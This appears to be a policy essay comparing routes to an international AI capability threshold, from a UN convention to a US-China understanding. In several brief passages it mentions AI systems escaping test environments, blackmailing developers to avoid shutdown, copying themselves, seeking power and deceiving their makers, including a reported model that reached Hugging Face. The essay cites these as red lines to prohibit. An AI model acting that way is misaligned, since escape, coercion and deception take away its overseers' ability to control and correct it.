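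A UN convention on AI thresholds would begin with a General Assembly resolution that opens talks and sets their voting rules. The UN's cybercrime convention took five years from that step to adoption. Ratification would add at least a year or two, and in the United States it requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. The AI convention would most likely fail in the Senate, or earlier if the talks adopted a strict consensus rule.

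If a treaty takes five years to negotiate, test scores written into it in the first year would be useless by the end. Putting the scores in an annex solves this problem only if the parties can change the annex quickly. Adding a chemical to the chemical weapons schedules takes about a year even when nobody objects, which is too slow for AI tests. An AI convention could let its standing body set a temporary threshold that applies at once and lapses after twelve months unless the parties confirm it. This would give experts real power over the states' companies, but the time limit would restrict it.

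### What the Secretary-General has asked for

António Guterres's proposal could become the first stage of such a convention. On September 16, 2026, he called for a shared understanding of how to identify when more powerful systems may need stronger safeguards (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). This is close to a definition of a capability threshold. Six days later, he called for curbs on AI in his last address to the General Assembly (CNA, *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars*, 2026).

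In Bridgetown on November 23, the UN chief called on states to develop a "globally inclusive and principles-based" framework for AI risk, with independent oversight, within a year (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). He also wanted support for countries that could not apply the measures alone (allAfrica, 2026). The next day, he compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy in a speech to the Security Council. He said these had earned trust because governments held their makers to account (Xinhua).

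Guterres has also called for common baselines and common ways to evaluate risks. His proposals now cover most parts of a threshold, but they don't specify the capability to be measured, the test or the value that marks the threshold. He has also left the legal form open. The General Assembly could adopt a framework as a recommendation by his deadline of November 2027, but a convention would almost certainly take longer. The term "principles-based" also suggests a text without numbers, so governments could meet the deadline without agreeing on a threshold.

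Secretary-General Guterres cannot vote for a framework or require governments to negotiate one, so a government would have to sponsor a resolution. Barbados, his co-host in Bridgetown, would be a natural candidate. The next Global Dialogue, in May 2027, falls about halfway to the deadline. Guterres's term ends on December 31, and The Express Tribune reported in late November that governments had not yet selected a successor. He said he would advise his successor that humanity must control AI properly to keep control of its world.

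### Red lines and their deadline

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched by campaigners in September 2025, set an even earlier deadline. It urged governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" with strong enforcement by the end of 2026, and to hold all advanced AI providers to shared thresholds. With less than four weeks left, governments have no such agreement, and no negotiation under way could produce one in time.

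The red-lines campaign's deadline allowed fifteen months to reach an agreement that would have to include at least two of the United States, Russia and China. The landmine treaty, one of the fastest of modern times, took fourteen months from Canada's invitation to signature, but none of those three countries joined.

The Call left the choice of red lines to governments. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, was more specific when he told the Human Rights Council on September 7, 2026 that AI is "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). He asked the countries that host AI development, and those in its supply chains, to agree on what AI should never be allowed to do.

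The OpenAI research model that reached Hugging Face in July was too powerful by Türk's standard. But whether a model escapes also depends on how well its developer built the test environment, so a model that escapes may be much weaker than one that stays contained. Escape is therefore an unreliable measure of ability, though it is a good reason to require an investigation.

Chinese and Western scientists agreed on a fuller list at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), whose participants include Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. Their March 2024 Beijing statement sets five red lines: AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek undue power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on their own, or deceive their makers about whether they could do these things.

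Later that year in Venice, the scientists called for an international body to ensure that states adopt minimum measures, including registration of models and "tripwires" that signal danger. In Shanghai in July 2025, they again called for verifiable red lines and for a body to coordinate national safety authorities. The lists show that experts from both countries can agree on wording about biological weapons and cyberattacks. The lists do not define "substantially", just as governments did not define "meaningfully" in Seoul.

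In a convention, red lines like these would form the general ban in the main text, and the tests and values would go in the annex.

### When a limit should loosen or end

A government deciding whether to accept a limit will want to know how it can leave. In July 2026, Finke examined this question for a hypothetical agreement between NATO members and China to cap training compute. The paper surveys arms control and environmental treaties, from the naval limits of 1922 to the Paris climate agreement. None specifies what must be achieved for the whole treaty to end. They mostly regulate how a dissatisfied state may leave.

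States have used withdrawal clauses in arms control treaties. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it was ending the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size and guns of warships. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing possible missile attacks by terrorists and rogue states. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 2003, and many members still do not recognise the withdrawal.

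Finke grades seven possible arrangements for relaxing an AI limit on criteria including accuracy and sovereignty. Accuracy is how well the condition for relaxing the limit tracks whether the danger has fallen, and sovereignty is how much freedom states keep.

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Ease of verification | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
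| A fixed end date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A state withdraws over extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| The parties specify the condition later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

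Progress in preparedness is the only condition with high accuracy, but nobody has agreed how much progress is enough. Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or let it end.

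A state could also withdraw over extraordinary events with four months' notice. Finke bases that period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre, which took about four months. If a country outside the agreement began building one, members would have time to leave and stay ahead. If there were no such country, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause.

Under the fixed term, a government that wanted to end the limit could reject every proposed condition and then refuse the extension, and its developers could spend the fifth year preparing, as Finke acknowledges. States may still insist on the protection of a fixed term for a total cap on training. A duty to add safeguards burdens them much less, so it could reasonably continue until the parties agree to change it.

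Finke also suggests that capability limits might not need conditions for relaxing them, because they would capture the danger directly. This is too optimistic for biology, where better DNA screening could make the same uplift less dangerous and better attack methods could make it more so. A capability threshold therefore needs a review that can either relax or tighten it.

### An agreement backed by market access

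A group of governments can act without waiting for the rest of the world by agreeing on a threshold and barring the sale of models that fail to meet it. They would choose a test, pass matching national laws and accept one another's certificates. Only their own legislatures would vote on this. A reasonable guess is that the process would take two or three years, or less for the EU, which already has the power to restrict a model's sale.

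Macron's proposal to tie market access to the Paris Call needs this kind of agreement. *Treaty-Following AI* also raises the possibility that "middle powers" could set conditions for access to their markets instead of leaving agreements to the leading AI states. The IDAIS scientists went further in Beijing. They wanted a country's access to global markets to depend on an international audit of whether its rules met an international standard.

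Banking offers a precedent. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989, publishes recommendations against money laundering. These are not a treaty, but the task force puts countries with weak controls on a "grey list", and banks then treat them with more suspicion. In a 2021 IMF working paper, Kida and Paetzold estimated that listing reduces the money flowing into a country by 7.6% of GDP on average. A small group can therefore give a non-binding standard considerable force if other countries need access to its members' markets.

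That force has a limit for AI. Suppose the company in the hypothetical case earns $40 billion a year, $10 billion of it in the coalition's countries. If the threshold requires $100 million worth of trials and safeguards, the company will comply to protect those sales. If it requires a six-month delay, the company can release the model at home on time and delay only its release in the coalition's markets, losing at most about $5 billion. A virus made with the model's help in a country where it was already on sale could still reach the coalition.

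Controlling market access therefore works well for getting safeguards but poorly for delaying a model worldwide. It also doesn't cover models that companies keep for internal use, and has little effect on weights that anyone can download.

Countries in the chip supply chain, which Türk addressed, have another way to apply pressure. The Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes that an international agency harmonise and monitor national rules, backed by an agreement to deny advanced chips to states without certified rules. Denying chips could work on a country that imports them, but it would be hard to use against the United States, whose companies design them.

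The agreement would probably fail if the United States retaliated with tariffs or if companies withheld their best models. Withholding models would leave hospitals, businesses and cyber defenders in the coalition with weaker AI than their competitors and attackers have. The coalition could reduce the risk of tariffs by applying the same published test to its own developers, such as Mistral. This would also help it answer a complaint that the rule was disguised protectionism.

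### Mutual recognition of national thresholds

Two governments could also keep their own thresholds and agree to accept each other's decisions. They would run both countries' tests on the same models, decide whether the results were close enough, and sign an agreement between regulators. This requires no international vote, and many governments could do it without ratification. It might take a year once the national thresholds exist.

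Countries currently have few AI thresholds that others could recognise. The EU has a compute threshold, American states have their own, and the US government has not published the level of ability at which it acts. An American proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would change this by having standards, energy, defence, intelligence and health agencies set a common scale of AI hazards within six months. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack and loss of control, and each level would have its own safeguards, as laboratory biosafety levels do. Many countries use similar biosafety levels although no treaty requires it, so other countries could also copy a good national scale for AI.

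Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, want to slow the arrival of AI above a specified level of capability. They think it may be good to begin with American rules, then extend them to other countries. They respond to the objection that China would pull ahead by arguing that American rules would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to train on and less advanced methods to steal. This is plausible while Chinese developers are behind, but it would not hold for one that had caught up.

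National action is faster than international agreement, and some governments may conclude that it is enough. The United States got two Anthropic models withdrawn in June without consulting anyone. In September, The Express Tribune notes, Trump hosted technology executives who agreed to a voluntary code on AI safety. But Guterres warned the same month that isolated, unevenly applied voluntary pauses that nobody can verify will not solve the problem. The Medicare breach supports his warning, since no American rule ensured that Australia heard about it promptly.

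Mutual recognition requires each government to show the other how it tests, which national action does not. But each country also has to accept the other's mistakes. Suppose one country requires safeguards at twofold uplift and another at threefold. If they recognise each other's approvals, a developer whose model gives 2.5-fold uplift could get it approved without safeguards in the second country and sell it in both. To prevent this, the agreement would need a minimum standard, so the countries would still have to choose a shared value.

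Regulators can also quickly lose trust in one another. Aviation authorities accept much of one another's certification work. But after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, China grounded the aircraft before the United States did, and Europe's regulator conducted its own review before letting it fly again. An AI agreement would probably fail in the same way, after one country approved a model that caused harm in another.

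### A US-China understanding, opened to others

An understanding between the United States and China would be the least legally binding route, but it would involve the two governments that matter most. Officials could agree on one test result to report, and their leaders could announce it together without needing a legislative vote. They could reach the understanding in months, but either leader could abandon it just as quickly.

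Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a joint promise that needed little negotiation. Each side had already decided, for its own reasons, to limit the role of AI, so they negotiated only when and where to announce it. Brookings suggests this as a model for the new dialogue. It would suit a biological threshold, since both governments fear the same terrorists. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) proposes an even smaller start, in which officials share information about some emerging threats and good methods of detecting dangerous abilities, while unofficial dialogues handle less sensitive matters.

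Craig Martin and Michael Kelly published a two-part article on the legal site Just Security in November 2026. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint in frontier development is the rational choice for both the US and China. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that governments can constrain both development and deployment in ways that they can verify and report and that independent auditors can check.

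Whether restraint is rational depends on how dangerous a race is and what each country expects the other to do. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that work without trust, but each side still needs enough confidence that the other is constrained. An invented example shows how much confidence might be enough. If both countries hold back, each gets 6 points. If only one races, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. If both race, each gets 5. Whether one or both race, there is a probability p of a catastrophe, in which case each gets −12 instead.

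When the rival holds back, holding back is better than racing by 20p − 2 points. When the rival races, holding back is worse by 3(1 − p) points. If c is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is the better choice when:

c > 3(1 − p) ÷ (1 + 17p)

At a 10% risk of catastrophe, the right side equals 1, so even a country certain that its rival will hold back would find the two choices equally good. At 20%, a country needs to be about 55% confident that its rival will hold back, and at 30%, about 34%. The points are arbitrary, and the example assumes that one country racing is as dangerous as two. But it shows why Martin and Kelly's conclusion will persuade a government that fears a catastrophe but not one that doesn't.

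Verification does not have to catch every violation, as long as it makes each side confident enough that the other is complying. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a team of Chinese and Western researchers, similarly say in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification can widen the scope for cooperation by giving countries more confidence that others are keeping their commitments. The confidence required also depends on the commitment, because some violations would do more harm than others. The United States would lose a warning if China hid a biology result that it should have reported, but it could lose its lead in AI if China secretly broke a cap on all training.

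Opponents of arms control worry that states would lose power by limiting AI. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) starts from AI's potential to amplify a state's power, which is why states are investing so much in it. A Lawfare article is similarly wary of any agreement, however well intended, that could limit the development or spread of American AI. This concern is serious for limits on general ability and on cyber capabilities that armed forces want. It is much weaker against biological safeguards on commercial models, because no government gains power when strangers can make a virus.

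China has the opposite worry, that a threshold would make the American lead permanent. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects Beijing to reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and wants the United States to be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. A cap on training would let the leader keep its best models while stopping others from building equivalents. A duty to add safeguards once a model reaches a given capability would avoid this problem. If the United States is seven months ahead, as Finke assumes, the duty would apply to American companies first and to Chinese companies when they reach the same capability.

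*Before parity*, an essay in China Books Review, proposes a "catch-up period" that would favour the country behind. When a new model crossed a defined threshold above the current state of the art, its developer's country would observe this period so that defenders could prepare. China would promise to do the same if one of its models moved ahead. But the essay doubts that China will negotiate seriously about control until it has comparable capabilities. If that is right, the most the two governments could agree on soon is a modest reporting duty.

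Other countries could join later, as they did with the treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom negotiated it in less than two weeks in July 1963 and opened it to all states. It was in force by October, and more than 100 states signed, but France and China refused and conducted atmospheric tests after it took effect. The three founders also each kept a veto over amendments. An AI agreement that gave later members no say in revising its test would attract the same complaint from countries such as Barbados.

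### The five routes compared

The scores below assume that governments adopt each arrangement in the form described. They do not measure how likely adoption is.

| Route | Mandate | Participation | Measure | Evidence | Response | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council resolution | Strong: covers security | Strong: binds every state | Weak: must borrow a test | Weak: relies mainly on national reports | Strong: every state must legislate | Weak: veto or committee consensus |
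| Framework convention | Strong, if negotiators include security | Partial: developers' home states may stay out | Strong: tests and values in an annex | Strong, if the standing body has access to models | Strong, for the parties | Strong, if a majority can change the annex |
| Market access agreement | Partial: products on sale | Partial: reaches foreign companies but not their governments | Strong: few governments must agree | Partial: no access to internal models | Strong for safeguards, weak for delaying release | Strong: members can act quickly |
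| Mutual recognition | Partial: depends on national law | Partial: needs willing regulators | Weak: few national capability thresholds exist | Partial: relies on the other country's tests | Partial: duties differ between countries | Partial: quick, but standards can drift apart |
| US-China understanding | Strong: the two can include any subject | Partial: most frontier developers, few states | Partial: one test result at first | Weak, until they agree on verification | Weak: notification at first | Partial: easy to change and easy to abandon |
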